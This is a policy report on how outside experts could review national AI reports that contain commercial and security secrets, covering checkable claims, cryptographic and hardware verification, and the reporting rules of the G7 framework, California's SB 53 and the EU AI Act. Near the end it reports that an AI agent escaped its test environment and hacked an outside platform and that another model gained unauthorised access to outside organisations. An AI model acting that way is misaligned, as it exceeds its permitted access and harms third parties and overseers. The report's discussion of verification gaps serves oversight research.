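# Expert review of national AI reports that contain commercial and security secrets

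## What a national AI report would say and why parts of it are secret

A national AI report would be a government's periodic account of how it is meeting its commitments on artificial intelligence, including what companies on its territory have done. Experts from outside that government would review the report and judge whether the evidence supports it. Much of that evidence is secret. Companies protect details of how they build their models, governments protect details of what they use them for, and some test results are dangerous no matter who has them. Reviewers therefore have to check the report's claims without revealing the secret evidence behind them.

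Such reports are part of a type of agreement called pledge-and-review. Each state decides what to promise and reports on its progress under common rules, and the other parties or their experts review the result. The best-known example is the 2015 *Paris Agreement*, adopted under the UN's climate convention (UNFCCC). Under Article 4, each state must file a new pledge every five years, each going beyond the last, and the secretariat keeps the pledges in a public registry. States need not fulfil their pledges, but they must take measures "with the aim of achieving" them.

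That freedom helps to explain why nearly every country joined. Keohane and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Paris*, report that governments had made 160 pledges covering 187 countries by mid-December 2015, and that they could choose the format and level of detail. The earlier Kyoto Protocol had set precise targets by negotiation; the United States refused to ratify it, and Canada missed its target and eventually withdrew. But Keohane and Oppenheimer also thought that pledge-and-review works only if outsiders can see what governments do. Otherwise they expected "unobserved reneging, accompanied by misleading governmental statements". In climate policy, outsiders have some evidence because fuel use shows up in trade and energy statistics. But a company can train an AI model in secret, and the public may hear nothing until the company releases it, if it ever does.

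No AI agreement in force requires states to write reports of this kind. The closest is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of European states, opened for signature in Vilnius. Article 24 would require a report within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Dutch government's Treaty Database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but not China. Only the European Union had ratified the convention, and it had not entered into force.

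Even in force, it would miss most of what matters for the riskiest systems. Article 3 excludes national defence, lets states leave out activities that protect their national security, and mostly excludes research on systems not yet available for use, so a powerful model halfway through training would usually fall outside it. The other international instruments are voluntary, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). They include a G7 framework that collects reports from companies and the safety commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit.

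### Three proposals that come close

*What AI Governance Demands*, by former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio (2026), gives the fullest sketch of pledge-and-review for AI. Palacio wants a framework "broader than national regulation and more flexible than a classic treaty". She takes the idea of voluntary commitments with regular updates and reliable measurement from the climate agreement. She also draws on nuclear non-proliferation, which she says shows that states that do not trust each other need testing, limits and verification to compensate.

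Her essay also appeared in Pearls and Irritations as *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*. The agreement she proposes would provide common definitions of frontier models, thresholds for closer scrutiny, mandatory incident reports and shared testing standards. It would also cover the protection of model weights and the use of AI in sensitive sectors. Independent testers would examine any system that put cybersecurity, biological safety, critical infrastructure or military decision-making at risk, and political bodies could impose consequences on those who ignored their commitments.

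The consequences depart from the Paris Agreement, which relies on political pressure. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* describes that approach as weak because states that expect no penalty can pledge too little. Palacio explains that verification would be hard because the United States and China each believe that falling behind would leave them vulnerable, which she calls a "recipe for secrecy". She does not say who would examine the secret evidence or what they could disclose afterwards.

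The British government's proposal is newer and thinner. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that Britain would use its coming presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. (Manchester is the venue of the 2027 summit, as IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) notes.) The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

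- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public hear about the risks, because developers are open about what they know and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and out of the reach of bad actors.

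A reporting system needs openness and independent checks. The plan as announced requires these of developers, but it does not require states to report on themselves or review one another. That may change, because the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) adds that the plan needs the support of the United States and China.

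In June 2025, the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of scientists who advise the UN, addressed the narrower question of proof. Its paper *Verification of Frontier AI*, which does not represent the UN's views, defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. It adds that verification of AI must not compromise a system's security or its owner's proprietary information. The paper suggests four methods: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware that attests to its own use, and protection for whistleblowers.

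The board holds that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. It would still begin with self-reporting, cryptographic records, or both, because chips that could do the attesting are years away. Experts disagree unusually strongly about such hardware. Optimists estimated that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars before it could be produced at scale, while pessimists thought it was impossible.

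### What a report would claim

The AI models at issue are very large files of numbers called weights. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers. Thousands of chips process an enormous body of text and other data, often for months, and adjust the weights a little at a time. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, explain that a run's size is usually measured by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so lawmakers use compute as a first filter for models that deserve attention. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros). A US executive order, since revoked, set one ten times higher.

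A frontier model is one at or near the front of the field. The UN Scientific Advisory Board defines the term by comparison with the most advanced models of the day, so a model can stop being a frontier model without changing. Safeguards are the measures that keep a model from causing harm or keep thieves from taking it. Some are built into the model, such as training it to refuse requests for help with a weapon. Others are outside it, such as filters on what users type or access controls on the computers that hold the weights.

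A government might report that no developer on its territory began a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP during the year without first notifying the ministry. This claim concerns quantities and dates, so chip inventories, electricity use and computer logs are all relevant evidence. It also covers every developer in the country, including any the ministry doesn't know about.

A report might make a claim about capabilities, such as that no model released during the year would enable a person without training in biology to make a dangerous pathogen. The evidence for this claim would come from tests, and the science of testing is immature. Scholefield and colleagues note that changing the wording of a prompt can significantly alter a model's results, and they cite the UK institute's own view that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. A low score may mean only that the testers wrote poor prompts,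 so a government could report its test results honestly and still be wrong about the model.

In its section on safeguards, a report might claim that every developer above the threshold stores its weights so that no single employee can copy them. A developer can easily write a policy requiring this, but the most direct way to find out whether the policy would stop an administrator with a grudge on a Sunday night is to have someone try to copy the weights.

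### What is secret, and from whom

Some of the evidence behind such claims consists of trade secrets, information that is worth money because competitors lack it. For an AI company, this includes a model's architecture (the design of its neural network), training data, training methods and planned release date. Even learning that a method works helps a competitor, who can then skip the experiments that failed. Competitors can also combine small disclosures. Training compute is roughly proportional to a model's size multiplied by the amount of data it trains on, so a competitor who knows the compute and either the size or the amount of data can estimate the other.

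Some security secrets concern a model's weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying for the training run, and can try to remove its safeguards. Companies therefore have good reason not to disclose where they keep the weights or how they protect them, and a report that described the protection in full to prove it sound would weaken it. Governments also keep military and intelligence uses of AI secret. Other secrets concern unpatched flaws, which are software errors that let intruders in and that nobody has yet repaired. A tester measuring how well a model can hack may end up with a list of them. Attackers may already be using AI. The Prime Minister's Office said that the speed and nature of a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's benefits system, suggested that AI tools had enabled it.

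The hardest material to handle is a test result that would itself help an attacker. The most persuasive evidence that a model can assist with a biological weapon, or that its refusals can fail, is the transcript or prompt that demonstrates it. A company can waive its trade secrets, but its consent does not make this evidence safe to publish.

Some secrets become safe to publish over time. A release date stops being secret on the day of release, and a software flaw loses most of its danger once users have installed the fix. But working instructions for a pathogen stay dangerous indefinitely, so a rule that delayed publication by a year or two would suit the first two cases and be reckless in the third.

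One fact can also be kept secret from different people for several reasons. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a "transparency-security tradeoff" that it finds sharpest where basic information, such as location or computing capacity, could reveal something more sensitive. The table shows what different readers might do with the same fact.

| Fact | A rival firm | A rival state | The public |
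|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used in a training run | Estimates the cost and size of the next model | Estimates national capacity, and what remains for military work | Little direct harm, but publication reaches both rivals |
| Where the weights are | Of little lawful use | Gains a target for theft or sabotage | Criminals gain the same target |
| Planned release date | Launches first | Of modest interest | Investors trade on it |
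| A prompt that defeats a model's refusals | Gains a selling point against a competitor | Gains a tool for misuse | Anyone gains the same tool |

A single "confidential" label is too coarse for the secrets in a national AI report. An official from a rival state could probably be told a model's release date, while an engineer at a competing company should not be. But the engineer may well be the safer person to tell where the model's weights are stored. So the question for each piece of evidence is who in particular must not have it, and the answer will sometimes rule out a reviewer who is otherwise well qualified.

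A government can also cite security to hide a broken pledge, the kind of reneging Keohane and Oppenheimer feared. Outsiders cannot tell whether it is withholding a figure for that reason or to protect a data centre.

### Three ways to report, and what to ask of each

Existing AI disclosure laws largely rely on self-reporting, in which the state or firm discloses what it has done and no outsider checks the account before others accept it. The Paris Agreement's rules for climate reporting provide for confidential expert review, in which a team of outside specialists sees the secret material and publishes only its findings. With aggregated disclosure, a government publishes totals or anonymised summaries instead of figures for each firm or model.

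Each method can be judged by what an outsider learns, what could leak, and which false statements it would catch. Disclosing more can help outsiders catch false statements, but it can also expose more secrets. A government that publishes one national total for training compute reveals little about any single company, but it also gives an outsider little to test.

The question about false statements needs particular care, because a report can mislead without containing a wrong number. Suppose that companies in a country carried out five training runs above the threshold, and the government reports four of them, each with the correct compute figure. A reviewer who checks those four entries will find no errors. To discover that the report is incomplete, the reviewer needs some way of learning about the undeclared run.

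## Turning pledges into claims a reviewer can check

An unlisted training run is an omission only if the government promised to list every run. A government that pledged to "develop AI responsibly" made no such promise, and a reviewer could read its whole report without finding a claim that evidence might contradict. Brundage says in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* that the risk of mistaken, fraudulent, and "too-vague-to-be-verified claims" grows as AI becomes more capable. The vague claims may be the worst for a reviewer, who can at least catch the other two kinds.

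Governments often leave key terms undefined. The Heritage Foundation (2019), an American think tank, complained that none of the past nuclear disarmament frameworks it cited explained what the US government meant by "final or fully verifiable". A 2022 US law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that there is still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident. The institute expects the same problem with "critical safety incident" in AI policy.

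*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the non-profit Safe AI Forum on 24 November, examines how the United States and China could turn governance goals into "concrete, checkable claims". It then discusses three complementary ways to verify those claims, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based.

### The parts of a claim

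A checkable claim is precise enough that stated evidence could show it to be false. It needs six parts:

- The subject is the set of companies, models or computers that the claim covers.
- The quantity or condition is what the government says about them, such as a number of training runs or a rule that every developer followed.
- The period is the span of time in which the claim holds.
- The tolerance is how far a figure can be off, or how many exceptions there can be, before the claim counts as false.
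- The evidence is the records, measurements or test results that the government offers in support.
- The holder is whoever has that evidence, which is often a company and not the government making the claim.

A claim should include a tolerance because no check is perfect, even if admitting to a margin of error looks weak. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues quote US Secretary of State George Shultz, who testified about a missile treaty in 1988 that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". If the parties don't settle the margin beforehand, they will argue about it once a figure turns out to be wrong, when each has a stake in the answer.

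Who holds the evidence matters because a reviewer who gets all of it from one company must rely on that company's word. A cloud provider's bills or an electricity supplier's meter readings are harder for a developer to falsify than its own records.

Someone also has to decide how precise the claims must be. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, lets companies design their own risk practices but requires them to disclose those practices, and government bodies verify the disclosures. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list the level of detail in these disclosures among the choices California faces in implementing the law. Between countries, the choice also involves translation. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since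 2019. According to CISS, the talks have produced three reports on terminology alone.

### Three kinds of check

The names that Shih and colleagues use suggest a division by what the reviewer has to trust: people, mathematics or equipment.

An oversight-based check relies on people with access. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who can read a company's internal logs and messages, question its employees and examine its hardware. To check that a developer notified the ministry before a training run, an inspector could compare the date on the notice with the first entry in the log of jobs sent to the chips. This needs no new technology, but the inspector mostly sees records the company made. Looking at the machines adds little because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, a person in the same room as a computer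 can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

In a proof-based check, the reviewer tests a mathematical relation between records. A cryptographic commitment is a simple example. Before a run starts, the developer adds a long random number to its training plan and puts both through a function that turns any file into a short code. The review body receives the code, which does not reveal the plan. A year later, the reviewers ask for the plan and the random number, run the same function and compare the codes. Changing even a comma would make the codes differ, so the developer cannot secretly rewrite the plan, though it could have filed a false one in the first place.

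Infrastructure-based checks use equipment in or around the data centre. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes power meters and monitors on the connections between chips, which would detect tampering and report their readings remotely. One claim they could help to test comes from Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*: that a set of chips is only running finished models and not training new ones. Training a large model usually involves heavy traffic between chips, so the monitors would offer some evidence. They could not show what the chips were computing, as the board acknowledges. (Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.)

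Some tools, such as the confidential computing built into recent chips, combine these approaches. A developer supplies a secret model, a tester supplies secret questions, and both inspect the program that will run. Each learns only the final result. Lawfare reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have piloted an approach that others could apply at scale today. The UN board doubts that the secrecy would hold against every state. Both may be right, since the Oxford Martin initiative considers the technique usable now for low-sensitivity computations but expects the most sensitive ones to require serious investment.

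Shih and colleagues say some of the mechanisms are more mature than others. Much of the hardware is still years away, so the first national AI reports would probably depend on oversight, with cryptographic commitments added because they require almost no resources.

### Three entries, from vague to checkable

The figures in these entries are invented. The first vague pledge is "We oversee the largest AI training runs." A checkable version might read:

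> In 2027, developers based in this country began four training runs of more than 10²⁶ FLOP, on computers here or abroad. The developers notified the ministry of each run at least 30 days before it began. The compute stated for each run is correct to within 10%. The developers hold the job logs, and the data-centre owners hold the billing records.

The words "or abroad" are there because developers can rent computers in another country, a workaround that the UN board warns about. The board also lists the amount of compute among the things outsiders can verify now or soon, so it is a good subject for a claim. But compute is only an indirect measure of danger. Harack and colleagues plan for the possibility that better algorithms will quickly make the same compute yield much more capable models. A government could then keep its promise about runs above 10²⁶ FLOP while smaller runs produced the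 worrying models.

The second pledge is "Our developers do not release dangerous models." It is harder to repair, because "dangerous" describes what people might do with a model in circumstances nobody has tried. The UN board observes that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, but that outsiders can check whether a developer followed a testing procedure. So the claim should be about a test:

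> Developers released three models above the compute threshold in 2027. In the 60 days before each release, an outside laboratory tested the version to be released. In each test, people without biology training planned a set of laboratory tasks, half of them with the model's help and half with only a search engine. The model raised the success rate by less than 10 percentage points, allowing for sampling error at the 95% level. The laboratory holds the transcripts and the developer holds the model.

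The phrase about sampling error can decide whether the claim holds. Suppose each half has 100 people, and 12% succeed with the search engine and 15% with the model. The measured difference is 3 points, with a margin of error of about 9.5 points either way. The true difference could be as high as 12.5 points, so the claim fails. With 400 people in each half and the same success rates, the margin shrinks to about 4.7 points, the upper limit falls to 7.7, and the claim holds. Without a stated tolerance, a government could run a tiny trial, find a small difference and declare the model safe.

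For safeguards, the vague version is "Our developers keep their models secure." A checkable one might be:

> At each of the three developers above the threshold, no one could copy a frontier model's weights in 2027 without a second employee's approval. This control was never off for more than an hour. In two separate weeks, outside testers with one administrator's account tried and failed to copy a dummy file of weights. The developers hold the access logs, and the testers hold a record of their attempts.

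Writing the claim out in parts shows that the testers can vouch for two weeks, while for the other fifty the reviewer depends on logs the developers kept themselves.

The next table sorts the contents of the three entries. "Public" marks what a government could publish, "reviewers" marks what only the review team should see, and "total" marks what could appear as part of a national figure.

| Part | Training run | Capability threshold | Safeguard |
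|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Public: which runs count. Reviewers: names of unreleased models | Public: the released models | Public: which developers count |
| Quantity or condition | Public: the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. Reviewers: compute of each run. Total: number of runs and their combined compute | Public: the 10-point limit. Reviewers: the tasks and each model's scores. Total: number of models below the limit | Public: the two-person rule. Reviewers: how each developer enforces it. Total: number of developers that passed |
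| Period | Public: the year. Reviewers: start dates | Public: the 60-day window. Reviewers: test dates | Public: the year. Reviewers: the test weeks |
| Tolerance | Public: 10% | Public: the 95% level | Public: the one-hour limit. Reviewers: details of each lapse. Total: number of lapses |
| Evidence | Public: types of record. Reviewers: the logs and bills | Public: an outline of the method. Reviewers: the transcripts | Public: the fact of the tests. Reviewers: the techniques the testers tried |
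| Holder | Public: types of organisation. Reviewers: data-centre sites | Public: the laboratory's name | Public: types of organisation. Reviewers: who can open the logs |

The agreed tolerance is public in every column, because a government that could keep it secret could also adjust it after seeing the results. Publishing the totals requires more caution. If a country has only one developer above the threshold, the national total is that company's figure. And if the testers managed to copy the dummy file, publishing even the number of failures before the developer had fixed the flaw would alert thieves that a flaw exists.

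### Accuracy and completeness

A report is accurate if it describes the listed runs correctly, and complete if it lists all the runs it should. To check accuracy, the reviewer picks a run from the list and looks for the logs, bills and meter readings behind it. To check completeness, the reviewer has to start with evidence from outside the list, such as a data centre's bills, and see whether the report includes every large job that evidence shows.

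Completeness is harder to check, partly because a single undeclared run disproves the claim, while no number of correct entries can prove it. Harack and colleagues list this uneven burden of proof among the main challenges of verifying AI agreements. Reviewers also get less help, because a government that wants credit for a listed run will help them find the records, but nobody who has hidden a run will.

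Measurement error makes the problem worse. Suppose a country has 100,000 advanced chips that average 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each. In a year, about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, they carry out roughly 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. If reviewers can account for that total to within 10%, the same tolerance as in the first entry, the error hardly matters for one listed run, but for the whole country it comes to 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to hide an entire run above the threshold.

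A reviewer can narrow the gap with records from companies that have no part in writing the report. The UN board describes a system in which developers give notice before training a highly capable model, and compute providers check that notice before granting access to their machines. Reviewers could then compare the providers' customers with the government's list. They could also start with chip production. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) includes inspections of chip factories to find out how many chips they make.

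These records would still miss some runs. A developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to check its notices, and a foreign provider may not answer the reviewers' questions. Harack and colleagues start from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread a run across several distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. Reviewers would then have to look at small sites as well as large ones.

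### Claims that are true and misleading

A report can be accurate and complete by its own definitions, but those definitions can be too narrow. A government might say that every model "released" in 2027 passed its tests, and leave out a more capable model that a developer uses only internally. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sketches rules that avoid this by requiring approval before any deployment, including internal use. Narrow definitions can also hide that a model exceeds a compute threshold. If a developer spends 0.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the first stage of training and 0.5 × 10²⁶ on later stages, the total exceeds the threshold, but no single run does if the report counts each stage as a separate run.

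Dates can also create loopholes. If a report covers only runs that developers "began and completed" during the year, a run that lasts from October to February will not appear in either year's report. A developer could also test a model in March, train it further and release it in June, and the government could truthfully say that the model passed. That is why the second entry specifies the version that the developer went on to release. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* recommends tamper-evident records of which model ran, and reviewers might use these to confirm that the tested and released versions match.

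Narrow claims can hide omissions, but making every claim broader would also cause trouble. Amodo wants the parties to agree on a narrow set of claims so that outsiders can check them while the weights, the training data and the test questions stay secret. A broad claim gives reviewers a reason to ask for more of this material and governments a reason to refuse.

The parties could limit the damage by agreeing on the definitions before anyone files a report, and by requiring each government to state what its definitions leave out. A government that would have reported "three models passed" would then have to report "three models passed, and developers used two others internally without testing them". It could do so without revealing how any of the five models works.

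## Relying on what states and firms report themselves

The simplest way to get a national AI report is to ask for one and accept the answer. Self-reporting needs no inspectors, and it exposes few secrets because the company or government decides what to disclose. Existing rules rely on it to different degrees. A G7 framework invites companies to answer a questionnaire, California penalises large developers that lie about catastrophic risk, and the EU can demand the documents behind a company's claims. All three collect reports from companies, so they show what kind of information a government would have for a national AI report.

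### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, began the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at its 2023 summit to develop common AI principles. That December its ministers adopted a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a framework for companies to report how they apply the code. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines the first round of reports for Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit. The framework has 39 questions on topics such as how an organisation identifies risks, secures its systems, handles incidents and labels AI-generated content. Organisations can write as much or as little as they like, and the OECD publishes their answers in full.

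By late November 2025, 24 organisations had reported, including nine from Japan and seven from the United States. Some develop large models, while others advise clients or run telephone networks. Three had fewer than ten employees. Their reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described practices across the whole company, ten combined these with material on particular models, and one focused on models. A reader comparing how two companies test for danger might find that one report describes a general policy and the other a specific model.

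Bogen and colleagues also found the answers hard to verify. Most organisations did not separate the measures they already used from those they were planning or trying out. They described red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, but rarely gave error rates or scores. This was partly because many questions asked whether an organisation does something without asking how. A company can truthfully answer yes to such a question without giving a reviewer any quantity, period or tolerance to check.

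The companies with the most to report did not always report the most. Some model developers under heavy public scrutiny had the staff to answer in detail but linked to their own policy documents instead. If a company later edits a linked page, its old report changes too, and readers can no longer compare one year with the next. (Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, which if anything makes this criticism more credible.)

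The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organisation to attest that its information is accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff confirm that the organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". They can ask for unpublished supporting information. They can also remove an organisation from the public list if its answers prove inaccurate or its conduct contradicts them, but this depends on someone discovering the problem.

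Self-reporting has some value even when nobody checks the reports. Bogen and colleagues think it helps companies find gaps in their own procedures and decide who is responsible for what. *From “black box AI” to operational AI transparency*, a post on the OECD's site, draws on the organisation's view that voluntary disclosures can together give policymakers comparable evidence. The first 24 reports differed too much to be compared in this way.

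The second version of the framework, launched on 28 May 2026, should help. According to the OECD (2026), it has a simpler structure and separate questions for organisations that develop models, those that build applications and those that use AI systems. More than 50 organisations have pledged to complete it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Fayston Preparatory School. Some pledges may not turn into reports, since fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped to develop the first version later filed one. None of the changes the OECD announced adds a check on whether the answers are true.

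### California's penalty for false statements

A company that misleads the OECD risks losing its place on a list, while in California a large developer that makes a false statement about catastrophic risk can face a penalty of up to $1 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes fine-tuning and other later changes, so developers cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a run into stages. Most of the duties fall on large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

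A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, protects unreleased weights and uses outside assessors. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. With each new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, the results and the extent of any outside involvement. Much of this codifies what major companies already claimed to do, according to a separate Brookings commentary, but a large developer now breaks the law if it ignores its own framework.

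The act has a confidential channel for reporting risks from models that a company uses internally, which a report about "released" models would miss. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks. The office receives the summaries through a portal described on its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. It must limit access to staff who need to see them, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. But a company that rarely assesses the risks of its internal use will have little to send, and the act requires the office to review reports of serious incidents but not these summaries.

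A developer can redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could seek the original during that time. But no official has to approve the redactions beforehand, so a company could hide an embarrassing test result by falsely calling it a trade secret.

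The rule against false statements covers materially false or misleading statements by a developer about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless statement still breaks the rule. The exemption protects a company that ran a reasonable test and got the wrong answer. Such errors may be a common source of false statements while the science of testing is so immature. Without the exemption, lawyers would probably advise companies to say as little as they could. But because these honest mistakes are exempt, someone other than a prosecutor has to find them.

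Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation. That is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company that counts as large. Fines for several violations could add up, and a public lawsuit would hurt the company in other ways. Still, delaying a major release for a week to deal with a bad test result could easily cost more than the fine.

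*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. ARI expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI was arguing against adopting the law nationally, but its description fits the law's text on this point.

### What insiders can add

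Whistleblowers are especially useful for checking completeness, because an engineer who worked on an undeclared training run knows that it is missing from the report. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe what they report, but not proof. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power over the matter.

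If the dispute reaches court, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

The act's weak point is that it protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who schedules jobs on the training computers, and so might notice an unlisted run, could fall outside the definition. The title's word "illusion" is too strong, because California's general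 whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations, though it helps them less if what they have seen is dangerous but legal.

Definitions also limit what companies must disclose. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But according to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. Under the final text, a theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. California could therefore correctly report no critical safety incidents under this definition in a year when someone stole a frontier model's weights.

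### The first year in California

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, writing in November 2026, treat the law as being at an early stage of implementation. They discuss basic choices, such as which companies it should cover and how officials should sort incident reports. They want California to improve its ability to evaluate models and to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends compulsory transparency as the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

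California's government is already looking for ways to rely less on companies' own accounts. On 18 November 2026, less than 14 months after the state's SB 53 became law, the governor's office proposed in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* that the state, instead of the companies, should set baseline standards. Companies would also have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. These recommendations are not yet law, but the governor had recently signed two bills that prepare for outside checks. One creates a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state registry of AI auditors.

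### What the EU can demand

The EU requires companies to document more than California does. Article 53 of its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The documentation covers a model's architecture and number of parameters, how the provider trained it, where the data came from, and how much compute and energy the training used. For the most powerful models, it also includes the methods and results of safety evaluations.

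Much of this information would be valuable to competitors, so most of it stays confidential. Providers need only publish a summary of their training content. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets and to request only the data they strictly need. A regulator can therefore see the compute figure for a particular model without the company's rivals seeing it. Neither the Hiroshima framework nor SB 53 guarantees this.

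The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit is €300 million. The Act also allows a fine for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply to a formal request, so a provider can be fined for an omission even if everything it does report is true.

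The first known use of these powers followed security incidents at AI companies. In the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission then demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

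OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office, which had specific incidents to ask about, judged those documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Formal proceedings could begin in December 2026 or slip into January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026).

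The Act may not apply to the incidents. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers them because the agents escaped during tests. If they are right, the EU could learn a great deal about a model on sale and much less about a more capable one still in testing. The AI Office must also review the information it receives, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Even a reply to a formal request is the company's own account, so the Commission has independent evidence only when it evaluates a model itself or appoints experts to do so.

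### What an unchecked report is worth

Self-reporting takes governments little effort because companies do most of the work, and it carries little risk of leaks because most secrets never leave the company. It also creates a record that can be checked against later evidence. Suppose a company states that nobody can copy its model's weights without a second employee's approval, and an engineer later learns that an administrator copied them alone. The engineer can point to the specific statement this contradicts, and a law like California's would provide grounds to sue over it. If the company had published nothing, the engineer would have a security concern but no false statement to point to.

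Companies sometimes report their own bad news. Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves disclosed the summer's incidents. But those incidents affected other organisations, which might have noticed and reported them if the companies had not, whereas an undeclared training run has no outside victim who could report it.

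That is why self-reporting does so little to ensure that a report is complete. A 60-page report can describe nine tests in detail and omit the tenth, which went badly. Fines deter this only if someone is likely to discover the missing test. Whistleblowing can reveal it only if someone in the small group that ran the test is willing to talk, or someone outside the group knows about it.

Fines and whistleblowers do little about sincere mistakes, such as a reassuring test score that resulted from poor prompts. No insider knows about the error, so finding it would require someone with different methods and access to the model.

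### When a government compiles companies' reports

A ministry preparing a national AI report would probably start by writing to the developers it knows about. If there are five, and each reply independently has a 90% chance of listing every training run above the threshold, the chance that all five are complete is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The national list is therefore more likely to be incomplete than any single company's reply, even though it carries a government's authority. The list is even less likely to be complete if there may be developers the ministry doesn't know about.

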